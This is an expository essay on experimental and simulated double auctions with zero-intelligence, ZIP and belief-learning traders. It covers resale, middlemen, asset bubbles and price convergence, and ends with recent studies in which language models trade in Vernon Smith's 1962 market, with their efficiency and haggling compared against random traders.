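These results do not isolate the effect of resale, because supply changed at random every period and nobody had a fixed role. When the experimenters gave half the students few units every period and the other half many, efficiency over the first ten periods rose to 85%, even with resale still allowed. One session with experienced students reached 99%. Much of the original loss therefore came from confusion about whether to buy or sell. Sherstyuk and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Dickhaut and colleagues, who ran double auctions with and without resale in stable conditions. Resale lowered efficiency and greatly increased the number of trades, so banning resale probably did help the markets that economists had used as their benchmark.

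### Middlemen who hold stock

Bosch-Domènech and Sunder (2000), in *Tracking the Invisible Hand*, extended the 1993 experiment to chains of linked markets. As Duffy describes it, producers sell in the first market, consumers buy in the last, and random traders between them buy in one market and sell in the next.

In the basic version, middlemen could not hold stock. They could buy a unit only if they resold it at the same moment, so each unit a producer sold went straight through the chain to a consumer. With chains of two, five or ten markets, prices and volumes quickly approached equilibrium and efficiency was close to 100%.

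Bosch-Domènech and Sunder then let middlemen keep units for later or sell units they did not yet have. Prices stayed near equilibrium in every market. But as the permitted stocks grew and the chain got longer, middlemen traded with one another far more than equilibrium requires, and efficiency fell. A likely reason is that middlemen still held some units when trading ended, so producers had paid to make units that no consumer received.

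Prices near equilibrium therefore do not guarantee an efficient allocation, just as an efficient allocation does not guarantee such prices.

The ban on stocks has much the same effect as the no-loss constraint. A middleman has no use for the good, so its value to them is whatever the next buyer will pay. A middleman who must resell at once knows that price when buying and can easily avoid a loss, while one who can wait has to guess it. *Tracking the invisible hand* (Bosch-Domènech and Sunder, 1996), an earlier version of the article, stated that want and scarcity "are sufficient" for linked markets to reach equilibrium. The published version states that they "can be sufficient", which fits the results better.

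### Assets with no fixed private value

Shares and other assets take this further, because most buyers expect to sell them again. Duffy and Unver (2006), in *Asset price bubbles and crashes with near-zero-intelligence traders*, tried to reproduce a well-known series of experiments in which people trade an asset that pays a random dividend at the end of each period. With T periods, an average dividend of d and a final payment of F, its fundamental value at the start of period t is:

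value in period t = d × (T − t + 1) + F

The asset's value falls steadily as fewer dividends remain. In the experiments, inexperienced traders usually start by trading below that value, then bid the price far above it, and the price crashes near the end.

Standard ZI-C traders cannot produce such a bubble, because a rule against paying more than the asset's fundamental value would prevent it. Duffy and Unver therefore removed that limit and gave each trader an account of money and assets. Traders could bid up to the cash they held, an ordinary budget constraint.

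The traders also needed some built-in behaviour. Each quote is a weighted average of a random number and the previous period's average price, so traders partly follow the crowd. The range of the random number shrinks as the fundamental value falls. The chance that a trader will try to buy starts at one half and falls over time, as if traders knew that trading would end.

A made-up example shows how a bubble can form. Suppose the asset pays an average of 10 in each of ten periods and nothing afterwards. Suppose also that the random part of a quote averages twice the fundamental value, the previous price has a weight of 0.8, and the starting price is zero. If trades take place at the average quote, the price is 40 in the first period, then 68, 86, 97 and 102. The fundamental value falls from 100 to 60 over the same five periods, and the price first exceeds it in the third. Later, the shrinking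 range lowers quotes, and sellers increasingly outnumber buyers.

Duffy reports that the simulated bubbles and crashes were comparable to those in the experiments. But he and Unver had chosen the weights to fit the same experimental data, so the match shows only that simple behaviour could produce bubbles. It does not show that auction rules alone produce them, since the imitation and the declining urge to buy are traits of the traders.

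The 1993 efficiency result could not carry over to this market either, because the asset pays the same dividends to whoever holds it. Unless traders differ in their attitudes to risk, they gain nothing as a group by trading it, so the largest possible surplus is zero and allocative efficiency has no meaning.

The resampling and linked-market simulations strengthen the case that rules matter, because changing the rules made a large difference to traders who had no strategy. The linked markets also narrow Gode and Sunder's result, as do the experiments on resale and assets. In Gode and Sunder's 1993 markets, every unit had a fixed value or cost that its trader knew and that no later trade could change, so a simple limit on bids and asks could prevent losses. Markets for goods that people buy to use often come close to this condition, but markets for goods that people buy to resell do not, and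 there a double auction with the same rules for matching quotes can allocate goods badly.

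## What does traders' intelligence add?

Random traders matched the students only on efficiency, even in the 1993 markets, which suited random trading well. The random traders' prices kept jumping, and researchers still dispute whether those prices converged.

Gjerstad and Shachat calculated the standard deviation of prices within each trading period and took the median over many periods:

| Traders | Periods | Median standard deviation of prices |
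|---|---|---|
| ZI-C programs | 150 simulated periods | 8.53 |
| People | Periods 6 to 15 of five sessions | 1.70 |
| Belief-learning programs | All 15 periods of ten simulations | 1.74 |

The figure for people makes them look slightly better than they were, because it excludes the first five periods of each session, when they were still learning. The figure for the belief-learning programs includes those early periods and is still nearly equal. ZI-C prices vary about five times as widely as prices in either group.

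The belief-learning program comes from work by Gjerstad and John Dickhaut. A seller of this kind uses recent bids, asks and trades to estimate how likely a buyer is to accept each possible ask, then picks the ask with the highest expected profit. Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 estimates the chance of a sale at 90% for an ask of 60, 60% for 70 and 20% for 80. The expected profits are 9, 12 and 6, so it asks 70. The timing of its quotes is random, but depends on its expected profit and how much of the period is left. Buyers work the same way.

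This takes memory and some arithmetic, which ZI-C traders lack, but the program doesn't infer other traders' plans. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that prices settle when traders have more than individual rationality but far less than full strategic reasoning.

### Two meanings of convergence

*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) points out that economists use "convergence" in different ways. Gode and Sunder meant that prices are close to equilibrium by the end of a period. Gjerstad and Dickhaut meant that after several periods, all trades are close to equilibrium on average, including the first ones in a period. ZI-C traders can converge in the first sense but cannot in the second, because they have no memory of earlier periods.

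How well they pass the first test depends on the market. Brewer and colleagues ran 1,000 periods with ZI-C traders in a market whose equilibrium was six trades at a price between 55 and 60:

| | Average price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | 67.0 | 23 |
| Last trade of each period | 52.6 | 12 |

The scatter of prices roughly halves by the end of the period, but the average closing price is slightly below the equilibrium range, and a standard deviation of 12 is large for a price in the fifties. The traders also made about seven trades per period instead of six, so extra-marginal units must have been trading regularly.

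Few people would say that prices had converged in a real market like this. Gjerstad and Shachat give the example of a wheat market where the first contract of the morning sells for $624, the next for $371 and the third for $736. Prices keep swinging until the last contract of the day sells for $514, which happens to be close to equilibrium, and the next day the swings start again.

The disagreement is partly about what a word means, so both sides can describe the same simulation correctly. But the stricter meaning is more useful to anyone who uses prices to plan. A farmer deciding how much wheat to sow needs to know roughly what it will sell for, and the last trade of a chaotic day is a poor guide to the next day's opening price.

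The same difference matters for Gode and Sunder's study of price ceilings. Once prices have settled, human traders presumably stop quoting prices above the ceiling, but ZI-C traders quote prices above it as often in the hundredth period as in the first.

### Where random prices centre

A market's prices could scatter widely and still be right on average. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that ZI-C prices are not even reliably right on average. The reasoning, as Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, a lecture series, sets it out, goes like this:

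1. ZI-C sellers' asks can fall anywhere from the lowest cost in the market up to the highest permitted price.
2. ZI-C buyers' bids can fall anywhere from the highest value in the market down to the lowest permitted price.
3. A trade needs a bid and an ask that cross, so the prices of trades come from the region where the two distributions overlap.

If that region is symmetrical around the equilibrium price, the average trade price is near equilibrium. Otherwise, the average differs from equilibrium by an amount that can be calculated in advance from the supply and demand schedules.

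Suppose, as an extreme case, that every buyer values one unit at 100, every seller has one unit with a cost of 50, and the market permits prices from 0 to 150. Buyers and sellers each get half the turns to quote. Bids range from 0 to 100 and asks from 50 to 150, so trades take place between 50 and 100, and by symmetry the average price is 75.

The equilibrium price is 50 with eleven sellers and six buyers, because sellers compete for too few buyers, and 100 with six sellers and eleven buyers. But the random traders draw the same quotes in both markets, because they ignore how many rivals they have. Their average price is 75 in both, 25 away from equilibrium.

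Giving every trader an equal chance to quote, as Gode and Sunder did, would help a little, because the eleven sellers would then quote more often than the six buyers and push prices down. But the average would still stay above 50, because no seller asks less than that. Human traders can struggle with schedules like these too, as Smith's unpaid students did when every seller had the same cost.

Cliff and Bruten call Gode and Sunder's results artefacts of their experimental set-up. That is fair for the average price but not for efficiency. In the example, six trades take place and each produces a gain of 50, so the random traders capture the whole surplus however far their prices are from equilibrium.

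### A trader that adjusts its margin

As an alternative, Cliff and Bruten offered the ZIP trader, short for "zero-intelligence plus". It never quotes a price that would lose it money, but it also aims for a profit margin:

seller's ask = cost × (1 + margin)

buyer's bid = value × (1 − margin)

Whenever anyone in the market makes a quote, each ZIP trader compares it with the price it would have quoted itself. A seller follows these rules:

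- If someone accepted the quote and the seller would have asked the same or less, it raises its margin, because it could have sold for more.
- If someone accepted the quote, the quote was a bid and the seller would have asked the same or more, it lowers its margin, because it would probably have missed the sale.
- If the quote was another seller's ask, nobody accepted it and the seller would have asked the same or more, it lowers its margin, because its own ask would have fared no better.

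A seller with nothing left to sell ignores the last two rules. Buyers follow the mirror image of all three.

The trader doesn't jump straight to the new price. It sets a target close to the latest quote, with a small random adjustment, and moves part of the way there:

change in price = γ × previous change + (1 − γ) × β × (target − current price)

The learning rate β determines how fast the price moves. The momentum γ carries over part of the previous change, which keeps one unusual trade from moving the price too far.

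Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 40% is asking 70, and then sees a trade at 80. If its target is 81, β is 0.3 and γ is zero, it raises its ask by 0.3 × (81 − 70), or 3.3, to 73.3. Its margin is then nearly 47%.

These rules let ZIP traders respond to competition without counting their rivals. In the market with eleven sellers and six buyers, five sellers are always left over. They see units selling for less than they are asking and lower their margins, so prices should drift down towards 50. Cliff reports in the lectures that ZIP traders found the equilibrium in markets where ZI-C traders had failed to, and Cliff and Bruten found that ZIP traders' prices were significantly closer to human traders' prices. In *ZIP60*, Cliff (2006) adds that ZIP traders also adjust when supply or demand suddenly changes.

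A market of ZIP traders needs eight settings, including the ranges for β and γ. Cliff first chose these by educated guesswork and later found clearly better ones with a genetic algorithm, which tries many settings, keeps the best and varies them. By 2006 he had a version with 60 settings that did better still. But he warns that settings tuned to a set of test markets may do badly in a real market that differs from them. Some of ZIP traders' apparent knowledge of a market may therefore come from the tuning rather than from what they learn while trading.

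### What a smarter trader earns

In 2001, a team at IBM led by Rajarshi Das ran markets in which people traded against either ZIP programs or a modified version of the Gjerstad–Dickhaut belief-learning program. The team divided each trader's profit by what that trader would have earned at the equilibrium price. Cliff calculates average ratios of 1.030 for ZIP, 1.023 for the modified Gjerstad–Dickhaut program and 0.876 for the people. The difference between the two programs is not meaningful, because there were only two experiments with ZIP and four with the other program, but both clearly beat the people.

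The IBM team called this ratio efficiency, but it differs from allocative efficiency, which can't exceed 100%. A group of traders can earn more than its equilibrium profit only if others earn less. If the people and the programs had equal equilibrium profits, the whole market captured about 95% of the surplus, less than ZI-C traders captured in 1993. The programs' skill earned them a larger share of the surplus, but there is no sign in these figures that it increased the total.

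More elaborate learning doesn't always improve a trader's results, either. In a 2021 article, Cliff describes recent trials in which two very simple strategies that never adapt outperformed several well-known adaptive ones in some circumstances. But a trader surrounded by random traders has good reason to look for a better strategy than bidding at random. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman let simulated traders choose from a small set of zero-intelligence strategies until none could gain by switching to another. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, to search a much larger range of strategies, and found some that earned more.

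### Markets that never run down

When people trade, the range of prices also narrows within a period. The cause could be mechanical, as it is with random traders, because the units with the highest values and lowest costs trade early and leave the market. Timothy Cason and Daniel Friedman found in 1993 that people tend to make the most profitable trades first. In 1996 they compared human trading with the predictions of three models: Gode and Sunder's, a fully strategic one by Robert Wilson, and one by Friedman in which traders are not fully rational. The order of trades is not enough to choose among the models, because random traders produce much the same order as people.

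Brewer and colleagues therefore designed a market without the mechanical cause. They ran three sessions, each with 16 students from the California Institute of Technology, who earned about $30 on average. One side of each student's screen showed private offers from the experimenter, which served as values for buyers and costs for sellers. The other side showed a public double auction where the students could trade with one another.

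The software passed each private offer on to the next buyer or seller as soon as a student used it, or after two minutes if the student had not. Supply and demand therefore stayed the same however much the students traded, and the high-value buyers and low-cost sellers never ran out. There were no separate trading periods, and the students knew only that new offers might appear at any time. Once or twice per session, the experimenters changed the supply and demand schedules without telling anyone.

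ZI-C prices never settled in this market, even over roughly 1.5 million simulated trades for each set of schedules, because every trade was a random draw from the same distribution. The students' prices did settle; in the first session, their standard deviation fell from 9.2 over the first hundred trades to 2.5 over the last 93 before the schedules changed. After the change, prices moved towards the new equilibrium.

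The table compares the students' final trades under each set of schedules with all the ZI-C trades (standard deviations are in brackets):

| Schedules | Equilibrium price | Students' average price | ZI-C average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55–60 | 63.4 (2.5) | 78.3 (26) |
| 2 | 180–185 | 164.7 (6.4) | 176.8 (22) |
| 3 | 55–60 | 75.9 (2.9) | 95.0 (41) |
| 4 | 180–185 | 172.5 (8.8) | 169.6 (31) |
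| 5 | 80–85 | 104.2 (3.0) | 118.2 (41) |
| 6 | 205–210 | 197.4 (2.4) | 193.5 (32) |

The students' prices were far steadier than the random traders', but they were not at the equilibrium price. Under the fifth set of schedules, they settled about 20 above it, and when the experimenters reused those schedules later in the session, prices averaged 102.9. The random traders' prices missed equilibrium in the same direction as the students' in all six cases.

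Brewer and colleagues explain the gap by how fast different units circulate. Suppose a buyer's offer of 200 gets used ten times in an hour because it is so profitable, while an offer of 60 gets used only twice. Over the hour, buyers have wanted ten units at 200 and two at 60, although at any one moment the market contained only one offer of each. Demand and supply curves drawn from these hourly totals cross at a different price than curves drawn from the offers at one moment. In schedules 1, 3 and 5, the best buyers had more to gain than the best sellers, so demand should grow more than supply and raise the price.

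This adjusted equilibrium fits the students' prices much better. It also comes within 9 of the ZI-C average under every set of schedules, which Brewer and colleagues call a bit puzzling. But nobody can calculate it in advance, because it depends on which units trade and how often.

The experiment is strong evidence that people steady prices in some way that the rules and the no-loss constraint don't. It doesn't identify how they do it, though memory of recent prices is an obvious candidate. The flow of units seems to strongly influence where prices end up, with or without intelligent traders. The experiment can't measure allocative efficiency, because a market whose gains never run out has no maximum surplus to compare the actual surplus with.

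### Efficient but not competitive

In a market for a single good, prices can be wrong without harming the allocation. But when people trade several goods, the terms of their early trades affect what everyone can afford later, and so who ends up with what.

The theorem of Hurwicz and colleagues implies that random traders who refuse losses should reach an efficient allocation. Gode, Spear and Sunder found in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* that zero-intelligence traders do this in double auctions too. An Edgeworth box is a diagram of all the ways to divide two goods between two people. But many allocations are efficient, and random trade could end at any of those that leave both people better off.

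Suppose one person starts with 8 apples and 2 loaves, the other starts with 2 apples and 8 loaves, and each measures their satisfaction as apples × loaves. Both start with a satisfaction of 16. An allocation is efficient here if each person has as many apples as loaves. Trades that make both better off can therefore lead to any efficient allocation that gives the first person between 4 and 6 of each good. In competitive equilibrium, an apple trades for a loaf and each person ends up with 5 of each.

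Crockett, Spear and Sunder (2008), in *Learning competitive equilibrium*, found a simple rule that takes traders from an arbitrary efficient allocation to the competitive one. The same economy repeats each period, and traders always start with their original goods. At an efficient allocation, everyone is willing to swap one good for another at the same rate. At the end of a period, traders use this rate as a price to check whether their final goods are worth less than their original ones. Any trader whose goods are worth less has subsidised the others and insists on giving a smaller subsidy next period.

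In the example, the first person might end the first period with 4.4 apples and 4.4 loaves. At a price of one loaf per apple, these are worth 8.8, while the original goods were worth 10, so this person has given a subsidy of 1.2. In the next period they refuse any outcome that requires as large a subsidy. If they now end up with 5.4 of each good, the other person has 4.6 of each, has given a subsidy of 0.8, and will likewise refuse to give that much again. The first person's possible holdings of each good have narrowed from between 4 and 6 to between 4.4 and 5.4, and with further periods they close in on 5.

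Crockett and colleagues prove that such a rule works, but not that people follow it. Crockett (2005), in *Learning Competitive Equilibrium in Laboratory Exchange Economies*, tested an earlier version with human subjects. In each five-minute period, the computer proposed a series of random exchanges. Each subject saw only their own part of a proposal, and the exchange went ahead if everyone agreed.

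A quarter of the subjects accepted practically every proposal that made them better off. Another 35% turned down some small improvements but didn't become more demanding from one period to the next. About 70% of all subjects gave no sign of learning across periods. Groups made up of the first two types still usually reached an efficient allocation within two or three minutes, and they didn't use the remaining time to hold out for better terms.

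This is close to what Gode and Sunder would have predicted if people replaced their programs. The subjects found the gains from trade without learning, and how they divided them depended partly on luck. But they had little to learn from, because they could not make their own offers. Crockett notes that a study by Gjerstad, in which people had many more options, found much stronger evidence that they reach competitive equilibrium by learning. Learning may therefore also depend on the rules, since traders can learn only from what the market lets them see and do.

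### Buying ahead

Learning affects efficiency itself when traders have to plan ahead. Miller (2002), in *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, placed zero-intelligence traders in a market that Miller, Charles Plott and Vernon Smith had designed for people in the 1970s. Each period had a Blue season followed by a Yellow season. Sellers' costs were the same in both, but buyers valued units more in the Yellow season and could buy them in the Blue season to keep until then.

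If nobody bought ahead, the equilibrium would be five units at $1.40 in the Blue season and nine at $2.00 in the Yellow. With buying ahead, it is seven units in each season at $1.70, and buyers carry four units over. Some buyers, but not all, therefore have to buy ahead for the market to reach this second equilibrium.

People found this balance by trial and error. In the first period of one session, they carried over a single unit, and prices rose in the Yellow season. They then carried over more, but in the fourth period they carried over too many, and prices fell sharply at the end. Efficiency was 92.6% in the first period and between 95% and 100% after that.

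The random traders averaged 87.7% efficiency over 2,000 simulated periods and never improved. They bought far too much in the Blue season, typically at prices above $2.00, and prices then crashed to about $1.34. In the most closely analysed runs, they traded nine units in the Blue season and three in the Yellow. Selling nine units in the Blue season requires a seller with a cost of at least $2.00, while selling only three in the Yellow leaves out a seller with a cost of $1.25 or less. No trader makes a loss, but the market loses surplus because the higher-cost seller trades in place of the lower-cost one.

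This result is partly due to a choice Miller had to make. Human buyers could decide which season to buy for first, but Miller programmed the robots to buy their most valuable units first, and those were mostly for the Yellow season. Robots that chose a season at random would presumably have carried over fewer units. In the 1993 markets the same ordering rule helped random traders, because it kept them from trading their less valuable units until they had traded the more valuable ones. A rule that works in one market can do harm in another, and the robots could not detect when it did.

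Planning is not the only case where learning raises efficiency. It also does so in markets without resampling, as *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* found.

### Random orders on a real exchange

The best case for leaving traders' intelligence out of a model comes from a real market. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) used London Stock Exchange data to test whether a model in which traders place orders completely at random could explain the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask.

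Some orders in the model trade immediately with the best available quote, using up the quotes nearest the middle and widening the spread. Other orders wait at a stated price. New waiting orders keep arriving at random prices and filling the gap, and traders also cancel them at random. Roughly, the spread is wide when immediate orders arrive quickly compared with waiting ones.

Farmer and colleagues measured how fast each kind of order arrived for 11 stocks and calculated the spread that random trading at those rates would produce. Their model explained 96% of the variance in average spreads across stocks and 76% of the variance in volatility. It had one free parameter and made no assumptions about what traders knew or wanted. Few economic models with highly rational traders fit real prices as well.

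But this success differs in kind from Gode and Sunder's. The traders in this model have no private values or costs, so the no-loss constraint doesn't apply and there is no way to calculate the surplus. Prices have no equilibrium to converge to and drift instead.

The model also takes its order rates from the real market, where people and their programs decide when to trade. A trader who sees a wide spread may post a quote and wait instead of trading at once, and many such decisions would change the stock's order rates. The model can calculate the spread from the new rates, but it cannot explain why they changed.

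## What happens when the traders are language models?

Language models have most of the abilities that Gode and Sunder left out of their programs. They can aim for a profit, read a record of earlier trades and change their approach. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes from the 1993 experiment that a market's efficiency comes mostly from its structure, and argues that rules matter even more when the traders are software. On that view, one might expect language models to do at least as well in a double auction as programs that bid at random.

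Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, used GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro as traders in the market from Smith's first 1962 test. Average efficiency ranged from 36% to 91%, depending on the model and the round.

### Smith's market with new traders

The market had eleven buyers, with values from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers with the same range of costs. Supply and demand crossed at a price of $2.00 and a quantity of six trades. In each run, all 22 traders used the same model.

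Each model had ten runs of five rounds, and each trader could trade one unit per round. A round lasted up to 300 turns. The software repeatedly picked a random trader that had not yet traded and asked whether it wanted to make a quote. As in the 1993 auction, when two quotes crossed, the trade took place at the older quote's price, and the market otherwise kept a quote only if it beat the best one on its own side.

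The traders saw their own value or cost, the best bid and ask, and the history of earlier quotes and trades. Their instructions were to maximise profit and never to trade at a loss. The market would have accepted a losing quote, so the no-loss constraint existed only in the instructions. This constraint matters a great deal with these schedules because the eleven values and the eleven costs both add up to $22, so the surplus would be zero if every unit traded.

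The largest possible surplus comes from pairing the buyer at $3.25 with the seller at $0.75, the buyer at $3.00 with the seller at $1.00, and so on:

2.50 + 2.00 + 1.50 + 1.00 + 0.50 + 0 = $7.50

The sixth pair gains nothing, since both are at $2.00, so five trades are enough for full efficiency.

| Model | Efficiency in rounds 1 to 5 | Average efficiency | Average surplus lost per round | Average trades per round |
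|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47%, 59%, 56%, 36%, 67% | 53% | $3.50 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83%, 70%, 66%, 58%, 72% | 70% | $2.30 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79%, 86%, 89%, 89%, 91% | 87% | $1.00 | 5.8 |

In its worst round, GPT-5.4 captured $2.70 of the $7.50. Gemini 3.1 Pro started well but made fewer trades in each of the next three rounds. Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily. Struski and colleagues were surprised that the smallest model did best, but they did not design the experiment to test whether size matters, and three models are too few to tell.

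They did not have an efficiency figure for Smith's students, but part of it can be worked out. The students made 5, 5, 5, 7 and 6 trades in the five periods. Only one extra-marginal buyer and one extra-marginal seller traded, and that must have been in the fourth period, which had one trade more than the equilibrium number. Given the prices in that test, they must have been the buyer at $1.75 and the seller at $2.25, whose participation reduced the surplus by 50 cents. Efficiency was therefore 93% in the fourth period and 100% in the fifth. In the first three periods it could have been anywhere from 67% to 100%, depending on which buyer and seller failed to trade. This was only one group of students, but by the end they were clearly ahead of all three models.

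### Prices, and an earlier attempt

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, had already run the same market with ChatGPT-4.0, using a separate chat session for each trader. The experimenters picked sessions at random, prompted them to post prices and matched any bids and asks that crossed. They ended a round when three final reminders had produced no new quotes.

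The table shows Smith's coefficient of convergence, the scatter of prices around $2.00 as a percentage of that price, for both studies and for Smith's students:

| Traders | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
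| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |

Jia and Yuan concluded that language models cannot reach equilibrium, because ChatGPT-4.0's prices fluctuated with no clear trend. Their results don't support such a strong conclusion. The model's prices were closer to equilibrium than the students' in the first and last rounds, and it made six trades in every round but one. A single series of five rounds also makes it hard to distinguish a failure to learn from bad luck in the second round. The experimenters updated the prompt with information about only the previous transaction, so the model had little to learn from.

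The newer models traded under two rules that ChatGPT-4.0 did not face, and both affected their results. They had to beat the best standing quote by at least a cent, and their rounds ended after a fixed number of turns. So the results also don't show that models have become worse at trading since 2024.

### One cent at a time

Struski and colleagues traced most of GPT-5.4's missing trades to the way it haggled. A typical round went like this:

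1. A trader opens with a quote that would give it a decent profit. The opening price varies widely from run to run.
2. A trader on the other side responds. With GPT-5.4, this first response was almost always exactly at the trader's own value or cost, which would leave it no profit at all.
3. The next traders beat the best quote on their side by one cent, the smallest improvement that counts.
4. The gap between the best bid and the best ask slowly closes. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the other side's price when the gap was about 50 cents on average, and GPT-5.4 mini's buyers did so at about 25 cents. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until there was no gap left.
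5. The 300 turns run out, and everyone still haggling earns nothing for that round.

If the best bid and ask start $1 apart, closing the gap one cent at a time takes 100 improvements. That is a third of the round even if every trader who is picked can improve on the best quote, and many cannot. A buyer whose value is $1.25, for example, cannot improve on a best bid of $1.50.

Waiting this long is usually a bad bet. Suppose the best bid is $1.90, the best ask is $2.10 and the next turn goes to the buyer at $3.25. Accepting the ask earns $1.15. Bidding $1.91 would earn $1.34 if a seller accepted it, so it is the better choice only if the chance of that is above 86%. (A buyer who expects to get another turn can afford to be a little more patient.)

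A different prompt might well produce more trades. The instructions mentioned a cap on orders but did not say what it was, so the traders could not easily tell how much time they had left. The prompt also asked buyers only whether they wanted to announce a bid higher than the current one. The rules explained that buyers could accept a seller's price by bidding at least that much, but the question encouraged them to raise the bid only slightly.

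Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model whose written reasoning the experimenters could read. When it raised a quote slightly, it tended to use words such as "maximize" and "increment". When it accepted a price, words such as "secure" and "guarantee" became more common. This fits a trader that first pursues profit and later focuses on completing a trade, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its choices.

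One-cent bidding also affects who gets to trade. GPT-5.4 averaged three trades per round. The three best pairs in this market would gain an average of $2.00 each, but GPT-5.4's trades gained only about $1.32 each, close to the $1.25 average for all six intra-marginal pairs. The traders with the most to gain were apparently not much more likely to trade than the others.

A plausible reason is that when everyone raises the bid by a cent, a buyer who values the good at $3.25 bids the same as one who values it at $2.25, so giving priority to the highest bid doesn't favour the buyer with the higher value, as it does among ZI-C buyers. One-cent bidding would do little harm if there were time for everyone to trade, but in a market that stops halfway it leaves some of the best trades undone.

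GPT-5.4 mini's buyers were less cautious. They often declined to quote, but when they improved the best bid, they raised it by more than 25 cents nearly 40% of the time. Over 90% of its sellers' improvements were a single cent. The buyers' larger raises led to trades, at some cost to the buyers, since the average price was above $2.00 in every round.

### Would random traders have done better?

These results can't be fairly compared with the 98.7% efficiency that ZI-C traders averaged in 1993, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. Gode and Sunder's programs could make many quotes in 30 seconds, while the traders in this experiment shared 300 turns. The 1993 market cleared all quotes after each trade, while this one kept a standing order book. The supply and demand schedules also differed, and the 1993 traders could hold several units. The resampling simulations showed how much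 such details matter for random traders too.

No published study appears to have run ZI-C traders and language models under identical rules. Some come close:

- *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) mixed language models with random "noise traders" in a market for one asset. Prices stayed closer to the asset's fundamental value as models replaced noise traders. But the noise traders had no private values or no-loss constraint, so this says nothing about allocative efficiency.
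- *BLAST* (2026) compared language models with a rule-based program in markets for radio spectrum. In one scenario's second-price auctions, the models reached 65% efficiency and the program 55%, while in another scenario the program led by 75% to 71%. These were not double auctions, and the program did not bid at random.

A rough calculation suggests that ZI-C traders would have done well in the 2026 version of Smith's market. With 300 turns and 22 traders, each gets about 14 turns, or more if others trade and leave. A ZI-C buyer at $3.25 bids above $2.00 in 38% of its turns, so it is almost certain to do so at least once in 14. Even a buyer at $2.25 has an 81% chance. The same chances apply to sellers asking below $2.00 if the highest permitted price is $4. Most of the valuable trades would therefore probably happen before the round ended. Some bids would be wasted because a better one was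 already standing, and extra-marginal traders would displace a few others, so only a simulation could give a proper figure. But 300 turns seem enough for traders that make large concessions, even if only by chance.

Language models may do better than random traders when each trader gets only one turn. In *Artificial Institutions*, four buyers and four sellers traded in a continuous double auction, each arriving once per round. They could accept the best available quote, post their own or pass. Efficiency was 89% for GPT-5, 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 80% for GPT-5 mini and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random traders with one quote each reached 44% in LiCalzi and colleagues' smallest markets, far below three of the four models, although those markets had 40 traders and different values. Choosing a good price matters more when there is no second try, and the language models could also accept a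 quote directly.

The same study shows that a model's performance depends closely on the rules. On average, models did better in call markets than in the continuous auction, but not every model did. With identical values and costs, Gemini 2.5 Flash captured all the surplus in call markets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 64%, less than it did in the continuous auction.

### Why profit-seekers miss good trades

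GPT-5.4's haggling was extreme, but any trader who wants a good price has some reason to hold out. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this makes some loss unavoidable between one buyer and one seller with private values. Each knows what the good is worth to them and how likely the other's possible values are. If the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no set of bargaining rules can meet all of these conditions:

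- The good changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and only then.
- Each trader acts in their own interest, given how the other behaves.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the bargain subsidises it.

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each names a price, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. If both were honest, every worthwhile trade would happen. But a buyer with a value of 0.6 who faces an honest seller can do better by bidding less:

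| Bid | Chance of a trade | Average price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.45 | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 0.30 | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 |

With the lower bid, the buyer loses every trade with a seller whose cost is between 0.40 and 0.60 but earns more on average. Sellers have the same reason to ask for more than their cost. Lecture notes from Ohio State University describe both sides as willing to risk losing some beneficial trades for a better price.

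When both sides allow for this, there is an equilibrium in which they quote:

buyer's bid = ⅔ × value + 1/12

seller's ask = ⅔ × cost + 1/4

These prices cross only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.52, so they miss a gain of 0.2. Overall, the pair captures 27/32, or 84%, of the possible surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other bargaining rules can do better in this example. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to pay an average subsidy of at least 1/6 per pair, which equals the average possible surplus per pair.

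The theorem doesn't apply to ZI-C traders because they don't act in their own interest. A ZI-C buyer at 0.6 is as likely to bid close to 0.6 as close to zero, whereas a profit-seeker would soon stop making the high bids. Random traders would capture only about 23% of the surplus in one round of quotes, but their willingness to make unprofitable quotes helps them when there are many rounds. The buyer at 0.6 and the seller at 0.4 have a 5.6% chance of trading in each round, so they have about an even chance of trading within 12 rounds and are almost certain to trade eventually. More rounds cannot raise profit-seekers above 84%, because the theorem covers every sequence of offers, and a trader who expects a better offer later will wait for it.

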